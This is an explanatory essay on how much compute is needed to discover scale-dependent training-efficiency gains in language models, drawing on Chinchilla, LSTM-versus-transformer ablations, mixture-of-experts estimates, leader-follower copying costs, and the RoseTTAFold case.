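# Discovery compute versus execution compute for AI efficiency gains that depend on scale

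## Discovery compute, execution compute and gains that grow with scale

During pretraining, the first phase of its training, a large language model learns by predicting trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). After every batch of tokens, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Developers can improve the model by using more compute (more arithmetic on more chips) or by finding methods that produce a better model with the same compute. Finding those methods also takes compute, because many ideas don't work and someone has to run experiments to identify the ones that do. Some methods help large models a great deal but barely help small ones. It is unclear how large the experiments for these methods have to be, and whether a developer who can't afford them needs to run them at all.

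For example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examined how to divide a fixed training compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Earlier work had recommended that, given ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer. The team, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model and text should grow at the same rate. They then tested that conclusion with one large run, training the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger and had used the same compute.

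A developer with far less compute can still use the paper's main finding, which is to train on about 20 tokens for every parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives that ratio for anyone who wants the lowest error from a fixed training budget. Applying it takes only simple arithmetic, so the developer doesn't have to train 400 models.

Even here, Meta did more than copy the published result. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. The list for Llama 3 includes Chinchilla's result and a second set of experiments of the same kind. Meta had read the Chinchilla paper but ran these experiments to measure the curve again, using more than half the compute that DeepMind is estimated to have used.

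### Counting the operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A simple estimate of the total for a training run is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Chinchilla, the estimate is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Barnett puts the experiments that came before it at about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under a fifth of that.

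Chinchilla uses all its parameters for every token, so its active parameter count equals its total. The two counts differ in a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the model into separate blocks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a router in DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on that token. The estimate uses the 37 billion. A model of the same total size that used every parameter would take about 18 times as much compute to train on the same text.

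### From an idea to a finished model

Researchers come up with a new idea, which takes almost no compute, and test it in small models. If it works there, they validate it in a model near the size of the one they plan to build. The developer then does the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Discovery compute is all the compute used before the final run, including on failed attempts, and execution compute is the compute used for the final run.

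The standard small test is the ablation, which compares a model trained with a component to the same model trained without it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for each variant, and recorded how much compute each variant needed to reach the same error. A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44.

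Such tests take little compute, but a developer who has tested each component separately still has to test them together, because the combined gain can differ from what the separate results suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four modern components at once, they measured the modern version as 1.33 times as efficient as the older one, compared with the 3.55 times predicted from the separate results.

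Validation could require a lot of compute. Suppose a developer plans a final run of 10^25 FLOP and has five promising ideas. It tests each at a tenth of that size, plus one run of the old method for comparison. Those six runs use 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60 percent of the final run. If four of the ideas fail, the compute used to test them still counts toward discovering the fifth, because nobody knew beforehand which one would work. Another developer who reads about the fifth idea doesn't have to test the other four.

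Published figures rarely include all of this. Barnett counted the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, and points out that this misses failed attempts and, often, later validation at scale. The figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute the discovery required, since researchers with less compute might have found the same thing with fewer or smaller experiments. Arguments about discovery compute often confuse these two quantities.

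A single training run can also serve as both discovery and execution. Chinchilla's large run both tested the team's prediction and produced the finished model. Discovery used about 1 × 10^23 FLOP if that run counts as execution, and nearly seven times as much if it counts as validation. Developers have good reason to combine the two when they can because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, they can typically train their largest models only once.

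Discovery compute is only part of the compute a company uses before its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use "R&D compute" to mean all compute that goes into research and training rather than serving users. This includes experiments, models the company never releases, and synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. A follower may need synthetic data just as much as the leader did, regardless of who first thought of using it.

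### Why the size of the test matters

To see why a small test might miss a good idea, it helps to start with loss, the measure of a model's error in predicting text. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from a model's size, data or compute. Researchers train a series of models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to models they haven't trained yet. Hoffmann and colleagues' version, for N parameters and D tokens, is

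loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model would have because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and 1.94 for Chinchilla's numbers. The total loss is only slightly lower, but the reducible part, above 1.69, is lower by almost a fifth.

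If a developer always divides its compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible part of the loss depends only on compute and falls as a power of it. We can then compare two methods by a single number, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 3, the new method matches the old one with a third of the compute.

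Let the reducible loss be aC^(-α) for the old method and bC^(-β) for the new one, with the same irreducible loss for both. The two match when

b × (C/f)^(-β) = a × C^(-α).

Dividing by b and raising both sides to the power -1/β gives

C/f = (a/b)^(-1/β) × C^(α/β),

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1-α/β).

If α and β are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every level of compute, so the innovation is scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster and its advantage keeps growing with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) shows the difference on a chart of capability against compute, where a constant gain shifts the line sideways and a growing gain makes it steeper.

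A gain can also shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) mentions one paper's finding that filtering the training data helps when compute is limited, but that not filtering at all is best when there is enough compute.

In an invented example, α/β is 0.924, so the exponent on C is 0.076, and the gain is 1.05 at 10^19 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.076, or about 1.19. Going from 10^19 to 10^25 FLOP takes six such increases, which together multiply the gain by about 2.86, raising it from 1.05 to about 3. The table compares this with a second invented method, which has a constant gain of 1.5.

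| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Growing gain | Constant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 10^21 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 10^23 | 2.11 | 1.5 |
| 10^25 | 3.00 | 1.5 |

A laboratory that tests both methods at 10^19 FLOP will prefer the one with the constant gain, even though the other method's gain is twice as large at 10^25 FLOP. It may not detect the other method's gain at all. At 10^19 FLOP that gain is 1.05, which lowers the reducible loss by less than half a percent if β is 0.093, the value that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for a modern transformer. A slightly wrong learning rate could easily hide that improvement. At 10^25 FLOP the same method lowers the reducible loss by nearly 10 percent and saves enough compute to train Chinchilla eleven times.

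The new method performs worse than the old one below about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, as in the first row. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt small models but would help large ones.

But a careful laboratory would test the method at several sizes. In the example, the gain is 0.74 at 10^17 FLOP, 0.88 at 10^18 and 1.05 at 10^19. A developer who saw only the first result would drop the method, but one who saw all three and trusted the trend would keep it without doing a large run. Forethought points out that measuring a constant gain takes one test, while measuring a changing one takes tests at many sizes. Developers don't know in advance which kind they have, so they have to decide how far to trust a trend from small experiments.

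The formula assumes that both methods follow clean power laws over the whole range, and some methods don't. If the old method stops improving, no amount of extra compute lets it catch up, and the gain is undefined. The switch from the earlier rule for dividing a compute budget to Chinchilla's doesn't fit the formula either. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gap between the two rules first narrows as compute grows and then widens.

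The gain also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. With that exponent, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows much faster than the gain in the invented example. The same transformer's advantage over another transformer with the same exponent would not grow with scale.

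### Leaders and followers

Here, a leader is a developer at the frontier with the most compute, and a follower is a developer behind it with several times less. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

Followers can benefit from a leader's work in several ways. The simplest is to read its recipe, the published description of how it built and trained a model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a small example. A.X K2, a model from a South Korean government project, has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers gave it 64 attention heads, the parallel units a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. In choosing that number, they drew on observations that the team behind Kimi,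 a Chinese model, had published.

A follower can also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, such as DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. The follower then skips both the experiments and the final training run, but it gets a finished model of a fixed size and does not get a tested plan for a larger one. Alternatively, the follower can train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation.

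Gundlach and colleagues argue that scale-dependent improvements can look modest until someone commits substantial compute to them, so a shortage of compute makes them harder to discover as well as to use. Denain and Wu, however, point out that if most of the spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

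## The case that discovery needs experiments near frontier scale

Some researchers argue that most of the gain in training efficiency so far has come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Such a method looks modest or even harmful in a small test, so a developer who can run only small tests will overlook or discard it, while one with far more compute will see its value. Josephson (2025) takes the strongest position in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate" and estimating that such methods account for perhaps 99 percent of all gains to date.

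The conclusion follows only if both claims are true. If most progress came from methods that help models of every size, small laboratories could have found most of it. Even a gain that grows with compute may be easy to spot in a small model.

### How much progress depends on scale

The most direct evidence is an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues that compared transformers with LSTMs. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer can use all the earlier tokens at once. The team trained LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, since a badly tuned LSTM would have made the transformer look better than it was. Then they fitted a power law to the best losses each design reached as compute increased.

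The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer roughly 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Under the fitted exponents, this advantage nearly doubles for every tenfold increase in compute.

Most of the other changes they tested showed no such pattern. With four components reversed, the transformer's loss fell with compute almost as fast as the modern version's. Switching to an older optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, also left this rate about the same. So they treat these improvements as scale-invariant.

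They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that modern methods are 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. Because separate gains multiply, they measure each one's share by its logarithm, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain.

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, by logarithm |
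|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Earlier rule for dividing the compute budget to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes together | 2.6 | 12% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent. But for small models, at 10^16 FLOP, the team estimates that all the algorithmic progress of the decade may come to a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they would expect from better chips over ten years.

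The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the widening gap. By the usual estimate, the largest transformer in the experiment took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure depends on extrapolating to about 65,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI, reviewing an earlier version of the paper, found scale dependence plausible but called the extrapolation heroic. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total also differs between versions of the paper, and the abstract they published for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML gives 6,930.

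In all of these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress. The fitted curves give the transformer about a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels. As a rough outside check, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, calculated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the original transformer paper's comparison of real translation systems. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the curves hold over at least the lower part of the compute range.

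Data is a harder problem for the argument, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published model recipes with public collections of training text, both from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. Over those years, better data multiplied efficiency by 12.0, while better model recipes multiplied it by 3.7.

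That result doesn't contradict the LSTM experiment, because the 2019 recipe was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest scale-dependent change. It does suggest that a lot of later progress came from work a small laboratory could have tested. But Patel and Han warn that their models may have been too small to show some gains from model recipes. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less in large models, which have room to learn from worse text.

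They also argue that much of the research on model design has served to make large training runs possible at all. As models and clusters of chips grow, the adjustments to the parameters can suddenly become enormous or vanish, memory can run out, and a run can become too slow to finish. A method that prevents such a failure shows no gain in a model too small to fail that way, so a compute-equivalent gain measured at 10^19 FLOP leaves this benefit out.

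*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that Gundlach's team ablated six innovations when the field has produced more than 40, and lists many from DeepSeek's and Kimi's models. A defender of the paper replies that the study covers only 2012 to early 2023 and that most of the listed methods are newer. The defence is fair, but it means the 88 percent figure describes a period that ended before most current methods came into use.

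### The dispute over mixture of experts

The most important of the newer methods is probably the mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues count as a constant twofold gain. They took that figure from earlier papers rather than training such models themselves, because the designs are hard to build and measure at small sizes.

Forethought objects that two papers on scaling laws for these models found larger gains that are still growing. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The second estimate is almost three times as large at a hundredth of the compute. Forethought leaves open which growth rate is correct, but both papers find that the advantage over an ordinary transformer increases with compute.

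Sanderson and colleagues, who also didn't train a mixture of experts, estimate the gain at a factor of 7 to 11. The 7 comes from comparing Google's Switch Transformer with an ordinary model that used the same compute per token. The 11 comes from dividing the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model by the 2.788 million that DeepSeek used for V3. This second estimate is weaker because the two companies used different chips and V3 had several other improvements, so the ratio can't isolate the effect of the experts.

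If the gain at the 2023 compute level is 7 and depends on scale, the estimated total rises from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and the scale-dependent share rises from 88 to about 97 percent. If the gain is a constant 2, the only two scale-dependent changes in the record date from 2017 and 2022. A gain that grows with compute would extend the pattern to more recent work by adding the design behind DeepSeek-V3. Gundlach and colleagues now accept that newer ways of scaling models with this design might depend on compute, but place them outside the years they studied.

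### What a small test can miss

Even if scale-dependent methods account for most of the progress, a small laboratory will still find them if its tests can identify them.

The invented method in the previous section had a gain of 1.05 at 10^19 FLOP and 3 at 10^25. A gain of 1.05 is hard to detect because training runs vary a little, for instance when they start from different random parameters. Sanderson and colleagues tested FlashAttention, software that speeds up the attention calculation by moving data around the chip more efficiently. It doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so its compute-equivalent gain should be exactly 1, but they measured 1.063 in a model of about 50 million parameters. Here the variation looked like a gain larger than 1.05, and it could equally have hidden a real gain of that size.

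For a single idea, repeating the test overcomes random noise with little compute. If a measured gain typically varies by 0.06 from one comparison to the next, a single result of 1.05 is very weak evidence of an improvement, but an average of 1.05 over six comparisons would be about two standard errors above 1. Six comparisons take twelve runs of 10^19 FLOP, which together use about one 80,000th of the compute for a final run of 10^25.

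Repeating runs takes more compute when there are hundreds of ideas to test, and it doesn't correct a mistake that affects every run, such as a learning rate that suits the old method better than the new one. However many runs the laboratory averages, it will still prefer the method with the constant gain of 1.5, because that method is better for small models.

Something similar happened with the rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI based the rule that Chinchilla replaced on experiments they ran in 2020. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the earlier rule's errors partly to the small size of the models, along with a flawed way of counting parameters and an unsuitable setting for the start of training. Gundlach's team also derived a formula for how much compute the newer rule saves. The formula gives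 a gain of a factor of about 1.01 at 10^19 FLOP, which no ordinary test would detect. The factor rises to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and to more than 40 at 10^25, if the formula holds that far. DeepMind corrected the rule with experiments that used nearly a fifth as much compute as Chinchilla itself.

Because of cases like these, Gundlach and colleagues think a shortage of compute hinders discovery, and they advise researchers to examine how each improvement changes with scale. Forethought adds that a large gain is easier to notice, even when researchers do the work badly. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, a poor version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and the gain would still be obvious. With less compute, a team needs better judgment and more careful tuning to notice the improvement.

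But Gundlach's experiment fits poorly with this conclusion. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and they showed both that the transformer was better and that its lead was growing. A gain of 7.9 at 10^15 FLOP is substantial, even though it includes the smaller improvements. However, the team already knew which design to test and could use settings that other researchers had taken years to work out. Somebody testing a new design has neither advantage, and may reject it because of poor settings before seeing how it improves with scale.

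The transformer's inventors also didn't need the largest training run of their day to see that it worked well. Sanderson and colleagues put the two models in the original paper at 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and the larger one roughly matched a group of rival models that had used about 50 times as much. Sanderson and colleagues call a method compute-dependent if its largest benefits appear at high compute, even if someone first found it in small experiments. Their coauthor Josephson goes further and says that such methods needed large amounts of compute to develop.

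### Methods that hurt small models

A method that makes small models worse would be harder to find than one with a modest gain. Sanderson and colleagues looked for such methods by training models with nanoGPT, a compact open program for building models like OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured a method's gain as the number of steps the standard model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number needed with the new method.

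They had classed two of the methods, multi-query attention and sparse attention, as compute-dependent beforehand. In multi-query attention, the attention heads share some of their calculations, which saves memory when the finished model generates text. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. They expected the other three methods to help at every size. These were FlashAttention, layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range) and rotary embeddings (a newer way of encoding word order).

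| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.673 | 0.931 |
| Sparse attention | 0.515 | 0.964 |
| FlashAttention | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| Layer normalization | 1.836 | 1.421 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.870 | 1.350 |
| The last three together | 3.483 | 1.800 |

Multi-query and sparse attention both wasted compute in the smaller model but wasted almost none in the larger one. A laboratory that tested only the smaller model would have rejected both.

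The experiment is too limited to support much more than that. It tested only two methods, which can't establish how compute-dependent methods behave in general, and it left out the two that matter most, the transformer and the mixture of experts. Multi-query attention is also a poor example because its purpose is to make a finished model faster and cheaper to use, which a test of training loss doesn't measure. Neither method's reported gain rises above 1, so by these figures the experiment never reached a scale at which a rejected method becomes valuable.

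The published numbers are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the standard version (3.535 and 3.418, compared with 3.542), which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. If the losses are correct, sparse attention had already overtaken the standard version at 110 million parameters, which would be better evidence for scale dependence than the gains in the table. It would also mean that a fairly small experiment was enough to reveal the scale dependence.

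Here, the combined gain from the methods that were supposed to work equally well at every size fell from 3.483 to 1.800 as the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, a developer who relied on the smaller test would adopt methods that do little for a large model. Two sizes and a fixed number of steps are not enough to tell whether it would continue.

### How close the tests must come to the final run

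People who build large models also worry about this second kind of mistake. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers try an idea at several sizes and check whether the results follow a curve. But he said "you never actually know if the trend will hold", and things that help a small model can hurt a large one. A laboratory that only does small, efficient experiments may drift toward methods that don't scale, so Douglas thought every pretraining team has to keep doing some very large runs.

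Douglas gave no figure for how large the tests have to be. A commenter who quoted him guessed that developers typically prove new training methods at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute. The comment appears under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a post by Greenblatt and Lifland about how much automation would speed up AI research. The commenter says they don't work at a frontier company and have no first-hand evidence or concrete numbers.

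If the guessed factor of 100 is right, a final run of 10^25 FLOP requires tests at 10^23 FLOP. Testing the five ideas in the earlier example would then use 6 percent as much compute as the final run, instead of 60 percent. A developer with 50 ideas would again need about half as much compute as the final run. A follower with only 10^23 FLOP in total could run just one such test and would have no compute left to train a model.

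Another participant in that discussion suggests that the scarce resource is experiments near the frontier, not total compute. Researchers in 2025 had more than ten million times as much compute as those who built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. But the largest training runs had also grown, so the number of experiments a laboratory could run near that size hadn't increased in proportion. On this view, a small experiment becomes less informative as the frontier moves further from it.

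One reply was that experiments much smaller than the frontier can still be very large in absolute terms, and it would be surprising if they suddenly stopped being useful. A laboratory could also settle for a smaller final model and do many experiments near that size. The defender of the frontier view answered that researchers could hardly have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which are too weak to learn the skill. That is a good argument for a minimum experiment size, but it doesn't show that the minimum rises whenever the largest training run does. Another reply pointed out that transformers and mixtures of experts are still in use after enormous increases in compute.

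The researcher Tom Davidson had objected that laboratories might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though they ran fewer experiments at true frontier scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, Nvidia's successors to the chips in Gundlach's experiment. Such experiments are small next to the training run for GPT-4 but need far more computing power than independent researchers can use. He concedes that these mid-sized experiments are probably enough to identify promising methods, without constant runs at the frontier.

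This claim is weaker than the one he starts with, and easier to defend. If an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a hundred of them need about four weeks for one test of 10^23 FLOP. A company with a few thousand chips can run such tests regularly. Testing twenty ideas this way, plus one run for comparison, would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or a fifth of the compute for the company's final run of 10^25 FLOP.

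## The case that followers can copy instead of discovering

Followers may be able to avoid most discovery compute, since they don't have to test the ideas that failed. Denain and Wu remark that copying could cost a fraction as much, but this depends on exploration taking up most of the spending. Their figures for OpenAI suggest that it may. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released.

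Someone who holds this view can accept that discovery takes tests near the size of the final run, and argue that only the first developer has to run them.

### How much copying saves

In an invented example, a leader has 40 ideas for a better training method. It tests each idea with 1 percent of the compute of its final run, which takes 0.4 final runs in total. It then tests the five most promising at 10 percent each, which takes another 0.5, and finds one worth using. Discovery has taken 0.9 final runs. A follower who reads about the winning idea tests it once at each size to make sure its own version works, which takes 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 final runs, or 88 percent less. If both developers also trained the old method at each size for comparison, each would use another 0.11, and the follower would save 78 percent.

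More generally, suppose the leader runs n small tests at a cost of s each and m large tests at a cost of t each. The follower copies k successful ideas and tests each one once at both sizes. Then

leader's discovery cost = ns + mt

follower's cost = k(s + t).

The follower saves a lot of compute if n and m are much larger than k, meaning that most ideas fail. The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions. Each row changes only what it describes, and all compute is measured in final runs.

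| Change to the example | Leader's discovery | Follower's tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.79 (88%) |
| The publication omits details, so the follower needs 10 small tests and 3 large ones | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 (56%) |
| All five finalists work, and the follower tests each of them | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 (39%) |
| Small tests identify the winner, so the leader needs only one large test | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 (78%) |
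| The same, but the leader starts with only 5 ideas | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 (27%) |
| Each large test takes 50% of a final run | 2.90 | 0.51 | 2.39 (82%) |

Copying saves less compute when small tests are reliable, because the leader then needs less compute for discovery. It saves the most in the last row, where promising ideas need very large tests. So if discovery requires experiments near frontier scale, a follower gains more by copying, provided it can find out what worked.

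A follower with a smaller budget may also have an easier prediction to make. The leader has to judge from a test at a tenth of the size whether a method will work in the full run. If the leader then publishes that it worked, a follower planning a smaller model knows that the method works at a larger scale than its own. The follower still has to check that the method works with its own software and data.

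But the follower still needs compute for its final run. Including that run, the leader in the original example uses 1.9 units of compute and the follower uses 1.11. Copying therefore lets the follower match a leader with 1.7 times as much compute, which is far short of a tenfold gap.

A follower saves much more if discovery takes up nearly all the leader's compute. Suppose everything OpenAI spent on R&D compute outside its final runs went to discovery. The leader would then use 10 units of compute for every unit of final training, and a follower still using 1.11 units could match it with about a ninth as much. This is an upper limit on the follower's savings, because some of the money paid for synthetic data and other work that a follower may also need.

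### When the leader doesn't publish

Leaders don't always publish their recipes, but Denain and Wu note that ideas also spread through rumours, and that competitors can study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps, because a company can then concentrate its efforts on it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did.

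His main example from language models is reasoning. After OpenAI released o1, the first model it had trained to work through problems at length, several other labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks after the announcement.

A follower might also find a secret method independently once it has enough compute, because large gains are easier to notice, as Forethought argues. A single test at 10^19 FLOP couldn't distinguish the invented method's gain from noise. At 10^23 FLOP, its gain is 2.11, which exceeds 1 (no improvement) by about 18 times the typical variation of 0.06 between comparisons.

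Forethought doubts that governments could prevent researchers from finding such methods while allowing training runs to keep growing. Although this argument is about government policy, it applies equally to a company following its competitors, because it depends on how much compute the researchers have, not on whether they are first.

However, a large gain is obvious only to someone who tries the method. A follower at 10^23 FLOP who has never thought of the idea, or has 40 others to test first, could still miss it. Forethought also expects new methods to become worth using as compute grows. By the time a follower can easily see the gains available at 10^25 FLOP, the leader may be finding others at 10^26. The argument is a good reason to think secrets of this kind won't last, but a follower could keep rediscovering them and remain behind.

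### RoseTTAFold

One well-documented attempt to rebuild a leader's system from limited information was in biology. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, in the CASP14 competition. Its predictions were highly accurate, but DeepMind described only the overall design at the competition's conference.

In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021), Baek, DiMaio and colleagues list five ideas they learned from the conference. One was to process the sequence and the distances between parts of the protein on two parallel tracks that repeatedly exchange information. Another was to train the whole network at once, from the final coordinates back to the original sequence. The team, mostly at the University of Washington, didn't know how DeepMind had connected the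 parts of its network, so they tried many ways of passing information between them.

Some of these attempts failed. The team measured each network's error in predicting the distances and angles between parts of the protein. Its best single-track network had an error of 5.14. The first two two-track versions it lists were worse, at 5.54 and 5.18. A third reached 5.01, and further changes and a larger network brought the error down to 4.50. A team that had thought of the two tracks by itself might have given up after the first result, but this team knew that DeepMind had made the idea work.

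The researchers then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which AlphaFold 2 did not have, and called the system RoseTTAFold. It was already competing in independent blind tests by mid-May 2021. They published their paper on 15 July, the same day that DeepMind published its own account, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

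RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2 percent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match the real ones, according to scores Ho read off a chart in the RoseTTAFold paper. He estimates that training took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10^21 FLOP for AlphaFold 2.

The RoseTTAFold figure is probably too high because Ho assumed that the team trained on 64 V100 chips for four weeks, but the team used eight chips. The team processed 64 training examples per update, which may explain the confusion. With eight chips and Ho's other assumptions, the run took about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly a seventeenth of AlphaFold 2's compute. Assuming the V100's top speed for this kind of arithmetic would raise the share to about a quarter. Neither estimate includes the experiments that came before the final run.

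So a follower got fairly close in a few months with much less training compute. It did not fully catch up, and Baek and colleagues think hardware may be part of the reason, a constraint that a more detailed publication would not have removed. Limited memory restricted the size of the networks they could explore and forced them to train on pieces of large proteins. DeepMind had also reported using several chips for days to make a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip for the network's part of the work.

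The case is also limited evidence about large language models. By Ho's figure, training AlphaFold 2 took only about a thirtieth of the 10^23 FLOP used for a single large test in some of the earlier examples. The case shows that a capable team can fill in missing details through experiments, but these experiments were small by the standards of language-model developers.

### The economics of imitation

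*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) compared the costs of inventing and copying 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Legally copying a product cost, on average, about 65 percent as much as developing it and took about 70 percent as long, according to Edwin Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on estimates from the companies that had developed the originals.

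That is a much smaller saving than the 88 percent in the invented example, but the two figures measure different things. Mansfield's imitation cost includes factories, equipment and the start of production and marketing as well as research. The closest comparison in the example includes the final run, which makes the copier's total 1.11 against 1.9, or 58 percent. This is close to Mansfield's average only by coincidence, since the example's numbers are invented. But in both cases the copier still has to build the product, which limits how much it can save.

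Copying costs also varied widely around the average. For about half the products, copying cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original development. For about one product in seven, it was no cheaper. Mansfield attributes many of those cases to the innovator's know-how, the detailed technical knowledge that comes from long experience with similar products and processes. Companies don't disclose this knowledge in patents, and competitors can't easily get it elsewhere. The companies estimated that patents raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11 percent. Competitors copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

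The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made a related argument around 1990. They thought a company's own research produces inventions and also helps it recognize and use what others have discovered, an ability they called absorptive capacity. If they are right, a follower can't safely limit its research to testing other people's successes, because its staff would gradually get worse at judging which results matter and at making them work. If maintaining that ability took 0.3 of a final run in the example, the follower would use 0.41 of a run instead of 0.11, and would still save a little over half of the leader's discovery compute.

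The RoseTTAFold team had plenty of this ability. Its laboratory had come second to DeepMind at CASP14 with an earlier system, so it had data, software and years of experience with the problem. A team new to the field would probably have needed longer to turn five ideas from a conference into a working system.

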